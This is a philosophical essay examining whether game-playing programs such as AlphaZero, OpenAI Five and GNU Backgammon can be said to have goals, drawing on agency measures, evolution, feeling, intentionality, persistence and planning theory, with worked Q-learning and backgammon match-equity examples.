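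The comparison with speed is limited, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a rule for converting a score for winning into a score for winning quickly. The measurers can also reply that different goals usually lead to different actions in some situations. Go programs trained to maximize points took risks that a program trained only to win would have avoided. Leela gave pieces away in won endgames, which counts against the hypothesis that it wanted to win quickly. If two descriptions of a goal imply the same action in every situation the system could normally face, the measurers cannot tell them apart, but the difference doesn't matter for predicting what the system will do unless somebody puts it in a new situation.

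Everitt and colleagues have some evidence that their measure captures something about the models themselves. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and two other tests of persistence gave similar rankings. However, all of these tests used blocks, and the researchers say a proper study would need hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that the measures can be useful when researchers apply them in suitable settings and state their assumptions openly. Chess is probably as suitable as any, because the rules define the outcome and the developers' code specifies how the search scores it. When a network has learned its own goal, researchers cannot look up the right outcome to measure.

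### Six traits and an agentic profile

Another approach is to list the abilities that make a system goal-directed and check each one. In 2020, Ngo proposed six such traits and treated each as a matter of degree. He thought OpenAI Five probably didn't understand its objective, but he didn't apply the full list to these two systems. Later research on them suggests the following.

| Trait | AlphaZero | OpenAI Five |
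|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | Almost none; its input describes only the game | Very little; its input includes its own hero, but nothing about the program |
| Planning: considering many possible courses of action | Strong; it examines hundreds of lines for each move | Uncertain; its state held information about its later actions |
| Consequentialism: choosing between plans by their outcomes | Strong; its search compares expected results | Uncertain, because nobody has shown that its predictions guided its actions |
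| Scale: caring about effects that are distant in space and time | Limited to the current game | Limited to the current game, and mostly to the next 14 minutes or so |
| Coherence: being united behind one plan | Strong; one search chooses every move | Fairly strong; five copies of one network shared their rewards |
| Flexibility: adapting plans as circumstances change | Strong on the board, weak if the rules change | Strong during a match |

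Kenton and colleagues comment that Ngo has a much stronger kind of agency in mind than they do, and that each of Ngo's six traits is open to interpretation. Self-awareness is an example, because AlphaZero's search predicts its own later moves and so models its own behaviour, but only as a sequence of moves on a board. However one rates its self-awareness, AlphaZero is near the top of the range for planning and near the bottom for scale. Neither an average of the six traits nor the single probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate would show this difference.

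Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also keep several dimensions separate, because they want to help regulators decide what kind of oversight a system needs. They rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (how far a system acts without human direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters to people), goal complexity and generality. Their examples include AlphaGo:

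| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets a 3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves without supervision, although people have to start and end its games and handle technical problems. Its efficacy is 1 because it acts in a simulated game and can change only the game's result. Its generality is also 1, since it plays only Go. AlphaZero's generality would be harder to rate. Each trained copy plays a single game, which fits level 1. But the same algorithm learned three board games, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example of level 2 is mastery of a related set of tasks, such as board games.

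The most surprising rating is for goal complexity, where AlphaGo scores below ChatGPT-3.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 2 because it pursues one unified goal, to maximize its chance of winning, through a complex sequence of actions. Higher levels are for systems that divide a goal into subgoals and balance them against each other. They also suggest plan length as a rough measure of complexity, and by that measure a game of Go would score higher than most requests to a chatbot. The 2 therefore describes the structure of AlphaGo's goal, and a regulator can infer little from it about how well AlphaGo pursues that goal.

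A system's profile depends on how people deploy it as well as on its design. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same underlying model can have very different efficacy depending on the tools and environment its developers give it. This supports a MIRI staff member's claim that chess programs are safe because of their small set of outputs. But giving AlphaGo internet access alone would change little, because its search considers only moves on a Go board.

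## Whether anything is at stake for the program

Someone could accept every score for goal-directedness and still deny that a game program wants anything. When a person wants to win, losing is bad for her because she is disappointed or loses money or standing. When AlphaZero loses, the game is scored −1 instead of +1, and the loss has no other consequence for the program. Several writers conclude from different premises that such a program has no goal of its own. Some argue that a machine only follows instructions, or that evolution didn't shape it. Others argue that it feels nothing, or that its goal exists only in the minds of its users. Each of these premises can be true or false independently of the others.

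### Following instructions

Fortnow gives the simplest version of the argument in his post on Computational Complexity. He thinks of every computer as a Turing machine, an idealized device that follows simple instructions to read and write symbols in a memory. Such a device can behave in extremely complex ways, and Rice's theorem shows that no general method can predict every program's behavior from its code. Fortnow warns against treating our failure to understand a program as evidence that it has desires. He writes that reasoning about computers as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

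The warning applies to anyone who infers a goal from complexity alone. But Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, so people can still understand a particular one. People do understand AlphaZero's search, and "it picks moves for their expected result" describes its mechanism.

A reader of the post asked whether Fortnow thinks brains do something fundamentally different from computation. If brains don't, then following instructions can't prevent a system from having desires. Fortnow's remark that goal-like behaviour is a property of training has the same weakness, since people get many of their goals from evolution and upbringing.

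In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, the philosopher John Haugeland says people are special because they can refuse to follow a rule. Even the moon follows a rule, he notes, if the rule is to keep going round the earth in a certain orbit, and a computer has to run whatever program has the highest priority. One might object that a person who disobeys an order out of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland calls this idea absurd, "and even vile", but he doesn't refute it in the interview.

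His test also seems too demanding for ordinary wanting, since a dog wants its dinner even though it can't decide what it ought to value. Another critic of machine goals takes almost the opposite view and counts a creature's inability to negotiate its goals away as a sign that they are real.

### What selection produces

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), calls it an unfortunate accident of language that we use the word "goal" for two very different things. Evolved creatures have bundles of non-negotiable drives that persist across contexts and come with a sense of self and a deep urge to stay alive, while digital systems have narrow, context-dependent targets and no self. A chess program closely fits the second description.

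Boudry developed the distinction in a debate about whether language models deceive people for their own ends. Neither a moth with deceptive markings nor its genes are aware of the deception. He argues that the genes still have an interest in it, because their share of later generations depends on whether it works. He calls this a "locus of interest" and says that a language model has none after deployment, because its future propagation doesn't depend on success. The same is true of AlphaZero in a match.

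In an essay for AI Prospects, Drexler reaches a similar view by comparing evolution with AI development. He points out that natural selection acts on whole organisms, and those that leave no descendants contribute nothing further. Every lasting feature of an organism has therefore had to serve survival and reproduction, directly or as a by-product. AI developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures for task performance, not for the survival of any individual system. He adds that rewards are "parameter updates that don't sum to utilities". A win in training changes the weights, but the program has no running total to increase.

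AlphaGo Zero resembled evolution more than most systems do, because each new network had to beat the current best to replace it. But training continued from the latest weights even when the new network failed, so what it had learned carried over to the next one.

Stockfish comes closer still. Its developers test proposed changes in thousands of games against the existing version and mostly keep those that improve the results. This meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: the versions vary, some do better than others, and later versions inherit what worked. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will meet these conditions and therefore evolve to be selfish. They say the conditions are minimal, and that the more people direct a process with foresight, the less it resembles evolution in the wild.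 They compare AI development to breeding domestic animals. But they think advanced AIs that reproduced without human supervision could become as selfish as wild creatures.

All this gives good reason not to expect AlphaZero to have an urge to survive, but it may not show that winning can't be the program's goal. Mules still want to eat, even though they are almost always sterile and finding food doesn't help them reproduce. Boudry could answer that mules inherited their appetite from fertile ancestors. But then what matters is a history of selection, and AlphaZero has one too, although its developers selected for strong play. Having a locus of interest also doesn't guarantee wanting, since neither the moth nor its genes want to deceive anyone.

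Drexler's conclusion is narrower than Boudry's. He accepts that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways, including when they learn by reinforcement. He denies only that goal pursuit is by default their organizing principle, as survival and reproduction are for an animal.

### Feeling and giving a damn

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden emphasized that AI systems don't care about anything. *Robot says: Whatever* (Boden, 2018) compares them with the hero of Henry James's *The Beast in the Jungle*, who turns out never to have cared about anyone. She writes that this makes him different from other people but not from AI systems, "for which nothing matters". That year she also told British Academy Review that robots "don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do", though she thought they might solve our problems in ways that don't suit us. The New York Times'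 *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her remark that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling".

Boden's argument involves both needs and feelings. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, a summary of her essay, notes that living creatures seek resources to maintain their existence. Engineers can imitate this fairly easily. In the comments on Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018), a blog post about Boden's lecture, one reader claimed that a robot vacuum cleaner returning to its charger is exactly analogous to a hungry person. Another replied that the robot is only a clever arrangement of switches and "wants" power at best metaphorically. They agreed about what the robot does, so their disagreement can't be about its need for power. The robot seems to lack the feeling of hunger.

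Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, gives a reason to think that purposes don't require feelings. The law requires a murderer to have had a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to kill, but it doesn't require any feelings, so Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*, could be guilty of murder. Dennett likewise ascribes purposes to Deep Blue, noting that Kasparov and his team could see in retrospect what its winning attack had been for.

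Dennett also thinks that a lack of emotion may help in chess. At one point Kasparov was attacking Deep Blue's king, and the machine calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn, which human grandmasters would not have dared to do. Outside chess, the neurologist Antonio Damasio found that people who lose their emotional responses through brain damage become bad at everyday decisions. Dennett suggests that chess is small enough for very fast calculation to make up for a lack of emotion. If so, people may well need feelings to pursue goals in an open world, but this doesn't show that pursuing a goal on a board requires them.

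The Conscious Entities post agrees with Boden that no current computer has anything quite like human motivation, but doubts that she has explained why. If the feeling of hunger helps cause eating, it is part of the natural chain of causes, and a machine could in principle have it too. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how feelings could be the source of human motives. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, which is one reason a computer might still lack feelings. If he is right, AlphaZero feels nothing, but whether it could have a goal without feeling would remain an open question.

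Haugeland was writing about language when he made his best-known remark about AI, that computers "don't give a damn". Without Why's *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* traces the line to a 1979 essay. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains the remark by saying that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience could diminish or enlarge it. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), an article in *Continental Philosophy Review*, treats giving a damn as a condition of understanding anything.

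In his interview, Haugeland applied the idea to science, arguing that a person who didn't care whether theory and observation conflicted couldn't be a scientist. By the same reasoning, a chess player has to care whether the game is still chess. AlphaZero fails this test, since it wouldn't object if someone stole a rook. It never makes an illegal move, but that is because its program gives it no way to. Dennett says that cheating is "literally unthinkable" for Deep Blue, so it would be odd to praise its honesty.

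Another commenter on the Conscious Entities post suggests how a system could care without feeling. On this view, a system cares only if it can weigh all its goals against each other. A sphex wasp does not qualify. It drags its prey to its nest and goes in to inspect, and if an experimenter moves the prey a few inches while it is inside, it starts the routine again, however often this happens. Mammals usually weigh one goal against another.

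When a chess player gives up her evenings to study openings, we can see how much winning matters to her. By this standard AlphaZero doesn't care about winning, because it has nothing else to weigh winning against. When it "sacrifices" a rook, it gives up nothing, because the rook had no value to it apart from the result. This seems the clearest sense in which nothing is at stake for the program, even if it chooses every move in order to win.

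A theory of feeling might still start from something like AlphaZero's value estimates. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on AI, begins his talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* with the idea that experiences that feel good or bad represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. The network's estimate of −0.9 for a lost position looks a little like such a representation, but it is only a forecast until the search compares it with the alternatives. Butlin treats consciousness as a further requirement.

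### A goal in the eye of its users

John Searle argued that a computer's goals belong to the people who interpret it. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. People outside think they are talking to someone who understands Chinese, but the man understands nothing. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, says the same argument would apply to any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena.

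In a chess version, a clerk has AlphaZero's instructions and weights in a library of binders. Positions arrive as rows of numbers. The clerk does the arithmetic by hand, which takes a few centuries, and sends back a number that stands for a move. The clerk needn't know that this is chess and doesn't want either side to win.

Haugeland agreed that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but called this "quite beside the point". The claim was that the whole system would understand, not the part that carries out the rules. Similarly, the clerk's indifference doesn't show that the clerk and the binders together have no goal, and together they would still find moves that beat grandmasters.

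Searle distinguished the features an object has regardless of what anyone thinks, such as its mass, from those that are *observer-relative*. A piece of metal is a screwdriver only because people use it as one. On this view, AlphaZero has the goal of winning only in the way that a screwdriver has the purpose of turning screws.

Suppose another community plays with the same pieces and moves, but says that a player who gets checkmated has won. They would see AlphaZero as an expert at losing, and nothing in the machine could prove them wrong. So whether AlphaZero is trying to *win* does depend on its observers. But both communities could agree that AlphaZero, unlike a screwdriver, steers towards something, namely positions in which the other side's king is in checkmate, and that swapping the +1 and −1 in training would reverse this. Searle would not have accepted this reply, since he held that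 even computation is observer-relative, but the sign in the code does change where the pieces end up on the board.

Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a frame of reference. If they are right, the same is true of people, so their argument does not support Searle's contrast between people and machines.

Haugeland had introduced a related distinction between original and derivative *intentionality*, which means being about something. A road sign's intentionality is derivative because the sign is about stopping only because people gave it that meaning. Many philosophers would say that AlphaZero's goal is also derivative, because it came from DeepMind.

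Dennett denied that human goals are original in this sense. In the 1980s, he imagined a person who wants to survive frozen until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to look after the capsule. The robot has to find energy and deal with dangers its builder couldn't foresee. Its goals come from its builder's wish to survive, but Dennett argued that humans are in much the same position, because natural selection built them as machines for preserving their genes. If the robot's goals aren't its own because they came from its builder, then by the same reasoning human goals aren't our own either.

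The comparison has one weak point, which is that the robot's builder had a purpose and natural selection had none, so it is unclear what humans could have borrowed. Even so, an outside origin alone can't disqualify a goal. Many players learned to value winning from a parent or a teacher, and we don't conclude that they are only carrying out someone else's wish.

### A history of success

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning gives a system goals, even if those goals have no survival value and the system feels nothing. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. One of its internal states correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when in that state partly because of the correlation. Dretske therefore counts the pecking as an action.

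Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to answer "panda" when its internal state correlated with pictures of pandas. It meets the conditions, but it isn't pursuing anything. Its training gave it the correct answer for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next.

In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a score, and its outputs affect the situations it meets afterwards. It therefore has to learn which outputs lead to situations where it can earn more reward. Butlin's example is Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

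$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received and $Q(s',a')$ is its estimate for the best action in the new state.

The game of noughts and crosses in which X played 5, 1, 7 and 3 shows how this works. Suppose the estimates all start at 0, there is no discounting, the program corrects half the error each time, and it plays the same game four times.

| Estimate after | Move 5 | Move 1 | Move 7 | Move 3 (wins) |
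|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Game 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Game 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Game 4 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Only the last move earns a reward, but by the fourth game some of the credit has passed back to the opening move. The program comes to choose the centre because playing there led to reward in earlier games.

Butlin counts a system as an agent if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that responds to this kind of usefulness. He distinguishes goals from functions. The heart's function is to pump blood, because natural selection preserved hearts for doing that, but the heart isn't an agent. A goal belongs to a whole system that interacts with its environment over an episode. He means this as an account of *minimal* agency, and says it doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

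OpenAI Five easily fits Butlin's account, although its goal would be the shaped and discounted reward it trained on, which isn't quite the same as winning. AlphaZero is harder to classify. Butlin says that planning with a model supplied by the programmer doesn't make a system an agent, and AlphaZero's developers gave its search the rules of the game. He also says that a system trained to copy an agent's choices is not itself an agent, and AlphaZero's network learned its moves by copying the search.

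The program as a whole probably qualifies by Butlin's standard. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, in which a system plays complete episodes, records how much reward followed each action, and then shifts towards the actions that did better. AlphaZero trains in much the same way. The network that the original AlphaGo trained on expert games would only be imitating them until the later stage, when it learned from the results of its own games.

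The account awkwardly implies that the noughts-and-crosses program that searches to the end of the game has no goal, because it never learned anything, even though it chooses every move by comparing wins with losses. Dennett had raised a similar objection to Dretske, asking why learning should be necessary when evolution or design could set up the same connections. Butlin answers that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He calls this reply simple but unsatisfying, and grants Dretske the point so that he can concentrate on other questions.

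The searching program is a more serious counterexample than a thermostat or a flower because it computes what would happen if it moved differently. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats this ability to model the outcomes of alternative actions as the essential property of an agent. By that definition, the searching program and AlphaZero are agents, but OpenAI Five's status depends on what its network was doing internally. So a history of success seems to be one way for a system to get a goal, but probably not the only one.

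### After the feedback ends

Kenton and colleagues held that a learned policy is generally no longer an agent once training stops, because it would not adapt to a changed world. Butlin rejects this view because he defines an action by its cause. A frozen network still produces its outputs because of what it learned, so by his definition it remains an agent. Kenton and colleagues' definition is useful for asking whether AlphaZero would cope with new rules, while Butlin's is useful for asking why it played a particular move.

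Ordinary usage supports Butlin here, since we say that a person who can no longer form new memories can still want a cup of tea. The case for a goal is stronger for AlphaZero than for OpenAI Five, because AlphaZero's search compares outcomes afresh at every move, whereas the case for OpenAI Five after training rests mostly on its history.

After training ends, losing has no consequence for the network itself. But losing probably wasn't bad for the network during training either. Its weights changed after wins as well as losses, and the changes after a loss tended to make it a better player.

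AlphaZero's network on its own forecasts results and suggests moves, which in Butlin's terms is its function within the program. The network and the search together choose moves because those moves are likely to win, so the program has the goal of winning a particular game. DeepMind's staff gave it that goal, and they are the ones a defeat could disappoint.

Dennett divides the credit for Deep Blue's win in the same way. Feng-hsiung Hsu, its main designer, deserves congratulations, as Kasparov's teachers do for Kasparov's wins. But Deep Blue found the moves and beat Kasparov, taking a pawn that Hsu wouldn't have dared to take.

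The program's goals can also conflict with its operators' goals. Whenever AlphaZero resigned a game, it served its developers' goals and undermined its own.

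## Whether a goal must last longer than one game

Another argument against AlphaZero having a goal is that a system with a real goal would keep it from one game to the next. AlphaZero's search stops when the game is over, and the next game begins with a new tree and no record of the old one.

### Four things "persistent" can mean

People who say a goal must be persistent may mean any of four properties, and a system can have some without the others.

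Tenacity means sticking to a target when something gets in the way, and it is the core of wanting in Soares's behaviourist sense. A long horizon within an episode means that results far ahead in the same game affect the present choice. Memory between episodes allows what happened in one game to affect how the system plays the next. A cross-game preference is one that only a result spread over several games can satisfy.

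Human experts make heavy use of memory between games. Epstein (2022) reports in *Playing for More than the Win* that a chess grandmaster typically keeps about a dozen well-practised openings and replaces a few each year. Grandmasters often travel to tournaments with a team that analyses each game as soon as it ends. The champion programs of the 1990s, by contrast, finished learning their evaluation functions before they competed. But using memory between games doesn't require a preference that extends across games, since someone could study an opponent's past games closely and still care only about beating him today.

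| | AlphaZero | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Tenacity | Yes, against any legal reply | Yes, within a match |
| Long horizon within a game | Yes; the result counts in full from the first move | Partly; a 14-minute horizon in games of about 45 minutes |
| Memory between games | None once its weights are frozen | Presumably none once its weights are frozen |
| Cross-game preference | None in its search | None in its objective, and no sign of one in its play |

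OpenAI Five's horizon was much longer than AlphaZero's when counted in decisions, but shorter as a share of the game. Fourteen minutes of Dota 2 is about 6,300 steps, while a whole game of chess takes about 80 moves.

### The argument from persistence

Boudry comes closest to arguing that goals have to last. He ties the goals of evolved creatures to a coherent sense of self, and says that current AI systems, if nobody asks them anything, will "sit there impassively until the end of time". He also quotes Drexler's observation that a single AI product may call up dozens of models for brief tasks, with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them. Neither writer sets the argument out in steps, but applied to AlphaZero it would go something like this:

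1. A system pursues a goal only if the goal persists.
2. A goal that exists only during one task does not persist.
3. AlphaZero's aim of winning exists only during one game.
4. So AlphaZero does not pursue a goal.

The opening premise is plausible if "persists" means that a system keeps pursuing its goal when it meets resistance. A program that gave up on checkmate as soon as its opponent defended would hardly be pursuing checkmate. But the next premise is about how long a goal exists. The argument works only if "persists" has a single meaning that makes both premises true.

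The example of thirst suggests that a goal need not outlast the task. A thirsty woman goes to the kitchen, finds no clean glass, washes one, finds that the tap is dry and goes next door. Ten minutes later she has had a drink and no longer wants water. She persisted through each obstacle, but her want had a short horizon, needed no memory of earlier thirsts and didn't involve any preference about how often she would drink that year. If a goal had to outlast the task, she would not have been pursuing one when she knocked on her neighbour's door, but she clearly was.

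A defender of the argument could rightly reply that her thirst comes from something that lasts, her body's standing disposition to produce thirst whenever it is short of water. But AlphaZero's frozen weights and search code also amount to a standing disposition to steer towards checkmate whenever it is given a chess position. That disposition exists between games, as hers does between drinks, so if standing dispositions count, the third premise is false.

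A person who can no longer form new memories can still want a cup of tea. The defender could require that memory link one thirst to the next, but that would exclude this person as well as AlphaZero. If a recurring disposition is enough, AlphaZero meets the requirement.

Boudry also says that evolved drives hold across contexts, and this is true of thirst, which can make someone leave a meeting or stop a car. AlphaZero's disposition does nothing unless its input is a chess position. But this difference concerns how widely a goal applies, not how long it lasts, and a goal can apply narrowly for a long time or widely for a few minutes. Drexler's point about short-lived models, also on Boudry's side, is correct but limited. A product made of dozens of brief model runs may have no goal as a whole, but each run could still pursue its own small task for as long as the task takes.

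The woman might also fill a bottle before a long walk, although she isn't thirsty yet. To do this, she has to care about a want she doesn't currently have, and people differ most from game programs in this respect.

### How people take up the aim of winning

Human players also acquire an aim when a game starts and lose it when the game ends. The philosopher Bernard Suits separated this aim from the others a player has. In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), he says a long-distance runner could truthfully give three purposes for entering a race: to take part, to win, or to cross the line ahead of the others.

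Crossing the line first can be described without mentioning the rules, and a runner could do it by cutting across the infield. To win the race, the runner must do it by permitted means. Similarly, a boxer who shot his opponent would keep him down for the count of ten but wouldn't win the match. Suits says the goal of taking part in a game isn't strictly part of the game. He calls it a goal "of life rather than of games", like wealth and glory.

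Drexler remarks that a system trained to win isn't trained to want to play often, or at all. Wanting to play is a goal about what to do with one's life, and AlphaZero doesn't have a life in that sense. But a runner can want to win today's race without ever wanting to race again, so AlphaZero's lack of a desire to play is no evidence that it doesn't want to win.

Suits also requires players to knowingly accept rules that make their task harder, just so that the activity can take place. AlphaZero has never accepted the rules of chess, since its search contains only legal moves, so by Suits's definition it doesn't play games. It only does what a player does after accepting the rules, which is to look for the best permitted way to reach a certain state of affairs.

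The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020), building on Suits's work, distinguishes in *Games* between the goal of a game, which players aim at while playing, and their purpose, which is their reason for playing. For a professional poker player who plays for money, achieving the goal also achieves the purpose. Friends playing at a party aim to win, but their purpose is to have fun, which they can do even if they lose. Nguyen calls this *striving play*, in which people adopt an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle.

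His evidence that people do this comes partly from his own racquetball games. He and his spouse took up the sport to keep fit, and he tries as hard as he can to win. But he would turn down free lessons, because he would pull ahead of her and the games would stop being enjoyable. He wants to win each game without wanting to win as many games as possible, so it would be a mistake to infer a cross-game preference for winning from how hard he plays.

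Nguyen calls an aim of this sort a *disposable end*. In a reply to Nguyen, Camp quotes his explanation that a person can drop such an end without much damage to their lasting values or identity. Camp adds that disposable ends are fairly common outside games, since people take up knitting or kickboxing for company or for their health.

Nguyen's best reply to the objection that such players only pretend to care is the children's game Telephone, in which players whisper a message round a circle and it comes back garbled. The result is funny only if everyone honestly tried to pass the message on, because players who garbled it deliberately would not have failed at anything. The players therefore really do have this aim, even though they drop it a minute later without regret.

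Nguyen also argues that players have to put their larger purpose out of mind during a game. His friend's ten-year-old son was beating his father at Monopoly, and enjoyed it so much that he kept slipping his father money to keep the game going. The boy's larger purpose, enjoying himself, interfered with his trying to win. AlphaZero has no larger purpose that could interfere in this way. Leela Chess Zero sometimes prolongs a won game too, but only because its objective doesn't reward winning sooner.

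### Plans, and who makes them

Unlike AlphaZero, Nguyen has lasting reasons for taking up the aim and for dropping it. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of planning describes how such reasons work. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, he gives the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan requires him to work out how to get there, and it rules out other options, such as buying a ticket to Paris for the same dates. It is also partial, so he can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. Once he has made the plan, he is under rational pressure to fill it in, to keep it consistent with his other plans, and not to reopen it without new information.

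Bratman argues in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) that almost all of our intentional activity is part of plans like these. A chess player enters a tournament in March, books a hotel, prepares for likely opponents and goes to bed early before the last round. Her wish to win any one game is part of that plan. In the abstract of *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman writes that people see themselves as agents who persist over time and who begin, develop and complete projects.

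Bratman's view does not support the argument from persistence. He writes that "not all goal-directed agents are planning agents". For him, planning is an ability people have in addition to the ability to pursue goals.

AlphaZero isn't a planning agent in Bratman's sense even during a game, because it looks many moves ahead without committing to a plan. After each reply it searches again and plays whichever move now looks best, even if it has spent many moves preparing an attack. AlphaGo Zero kept the statistics for the branch it had entered, so its earlier searches had some influence on later ones, but nothing in the program held it to an earlier choice. AlphaZero can work this way because its goal never changes and it can search again quickly. People make plans partly because they have limited time and attention for thinking things through.

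The people who run a program could supply the missing plans. DeepMind's staff had lasting reasons for deciding that AlphaZero would play Stockfish, how many games they would play and when to stop. Deep Blue's operators carried lessons from one match to the next. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in 1997, and Epstein writes that a newly recruited team of grandmasters received much of the credit for the difference. IBM's plans explain why Deep Blue was playing on a particular day in May 1997, much as Nguyen's plan to keep fit explains why he is playing.

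The operators and the program together therefore have roughly the structure of one human player, with the program having the goal and the operators having the purpose. The goal and the purpose can differ as much as they do in striving play, because DeepMind was willing to randomize AlphaZero's openings and lose more games to see more varied games.

The comparison fails because Nguyen has his own reasons for playing, which he can consider and which can lead him to stop when they no longer hold. AlphaZero cannot consult DeepMind's reasons, so they explain why a game takes place but not any of the moves. Still, this doesn't seem to mean that the program lacks a goal. A child whose parents enter her in a chess tournament that doesn't interest her may have no reasons of her own for being there, but once the first game begins, she may want very badly to win it.

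### Choosing moves by the match score

Some game programs take more than one game into account, and backgammon has had such programs for decades. Two players race their pieces around a board according to dice rolls. Each game is worth points, and in a tournament the first player to reach a set total wins the match. A player who is ahead can offer to double the stake. The opponent must either accept and play on for twice as much, or give up the game at the current stake. Only the player who accepted may double next.

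Players also play single games for money. Robertie, who has twice won a world championship at Monte Carlo, explains in *Match Play* that the only aim in money play is to make the best choice "in this particular game", whereas the aim in a tournament is to win the match. He gives a position in which the two aims require opposite decisions. Black has a 78% chance of winning, the stake is already 4 points, and Black has the right to double.

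If the game is played for money, Black should double. If White accepts, the stake is 8 and White loses an average of 8 × (0.78 − 0.22), or about 4.5 points, ignoring later doubles. White loses only 4 by giving up, so White gives up. Black wins 4 points for certain, instead of averaging about 2.2 by playing on without doubling.

Now suppose that Black leads 10–0 in a match to 15. White is almost certain to lose the match by giving up, so White accepts and immediately doubles again to 16. The whole match then depends on this game, which Black wins 78% of the time. If Black doesn't double, a win makes the score 14–0 and a loss makes it 10–4. Robertie's table of match chances gives Black 99% at the first score and 84% at the second, so Black's chance of winning the match is

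$$0.78 \times 0.99 + 0.22 \times 0.84 \approx 0.96 .$$

The double that was automatic in money play has become, in Robertie's words, "a colossal blunder". The pieces, the dice and Black's skill are the same in both cases. Only the results of earlier games and Black's goal differ.

GNU Backgammon, a free, world-class program, makes such decisions in two steps. According to Anthon's *GNU Backgammon Manual V1.00.0*, its neural network estimates how likely each kind of result is, as if the position were in a single money game. In a match, the program then looks up the chance of winning the match from each score that could follow.

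In one of the manual's examples, a player trails 1–3 in a match to 5, with the stake at 2. The player wins normally 30% of the time and wins a *gammon*, which counts double, another 30%. The other 40% are losses, a quarter of them gammons. On its own, the game is worth an average of 0.8 points to this player. In the match, a normal win ties the score at 3–3, a gammon wins the match, and any loss loses the match, so the player's chance of winning the match is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 45%. Because losing a gammon is no worse here than losing normally, a program that plays for the match can take risks that would be bad when playing for money.

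A program needs surprisingly little to have this kind of cross-game preference. It has to remember only the score from earlier games, and its network can stay unchanged because the preference comes from a table and a line of arithmetic. The preference is also limited, since winning a match by a large margin brings nothing extra and the table doesn't cover the next match.

### Giving up some of one game to win another

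The match score affects what a game is worth. A program could also have a reason to play one game worse to learn something for later. Suppose a player will meet the same unfamiliar opponent twice. In the first game, her usual moves give her a 0.5 probability of winning. If she instead tries odd moves to see how the opponent reacts, her chance falls to 0.3, but what she learns would raise her chance in the second game from 0.5 to 0.9.

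A player who counts only the current game declines, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. If she counts both games, she compares 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 expected wins with 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and explores. There are degrees in between. If she gives a win in the second game a weight of $w$, exploring is better when

$$0.3 + 0.9w > 0.5 + 0.5w, \qquad \text{that is, when } w > 0.5 .$$

"Counting both games" is also ambiguous, since a player might want as many wins as possible or might need to win both games. With these numbers, exploring is better for either aim, and it gives a 0.27 chance of winning both games, against 0.25 without exploring. If exploring raised the chance of winning the second game only to 0.75, it would still be better for a player who wants as many wins as possible, with 1.05 expected wins against 1.0. It would be worse for a player who needs both wins, because the chance of winning both would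 be 0.225 instead of 0.25.

The gain from exploring also depends on memory. A player who explores but forgets the first game gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 expected wins, which is less than 1.0, however much she cares about the second game.

| | Counts only the current game | Counts both games |
|---|---|---|
| No memory between games | Plays as usual | Plays as usual |
| Memory between games | Plays as usual | Explores |

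Three of these four players make the same choice, so a program that never sacrifices a game to learn something might lack the preference, the memory or both. AlphaZero lacks both, and its developers added the noise that made it explore during training.

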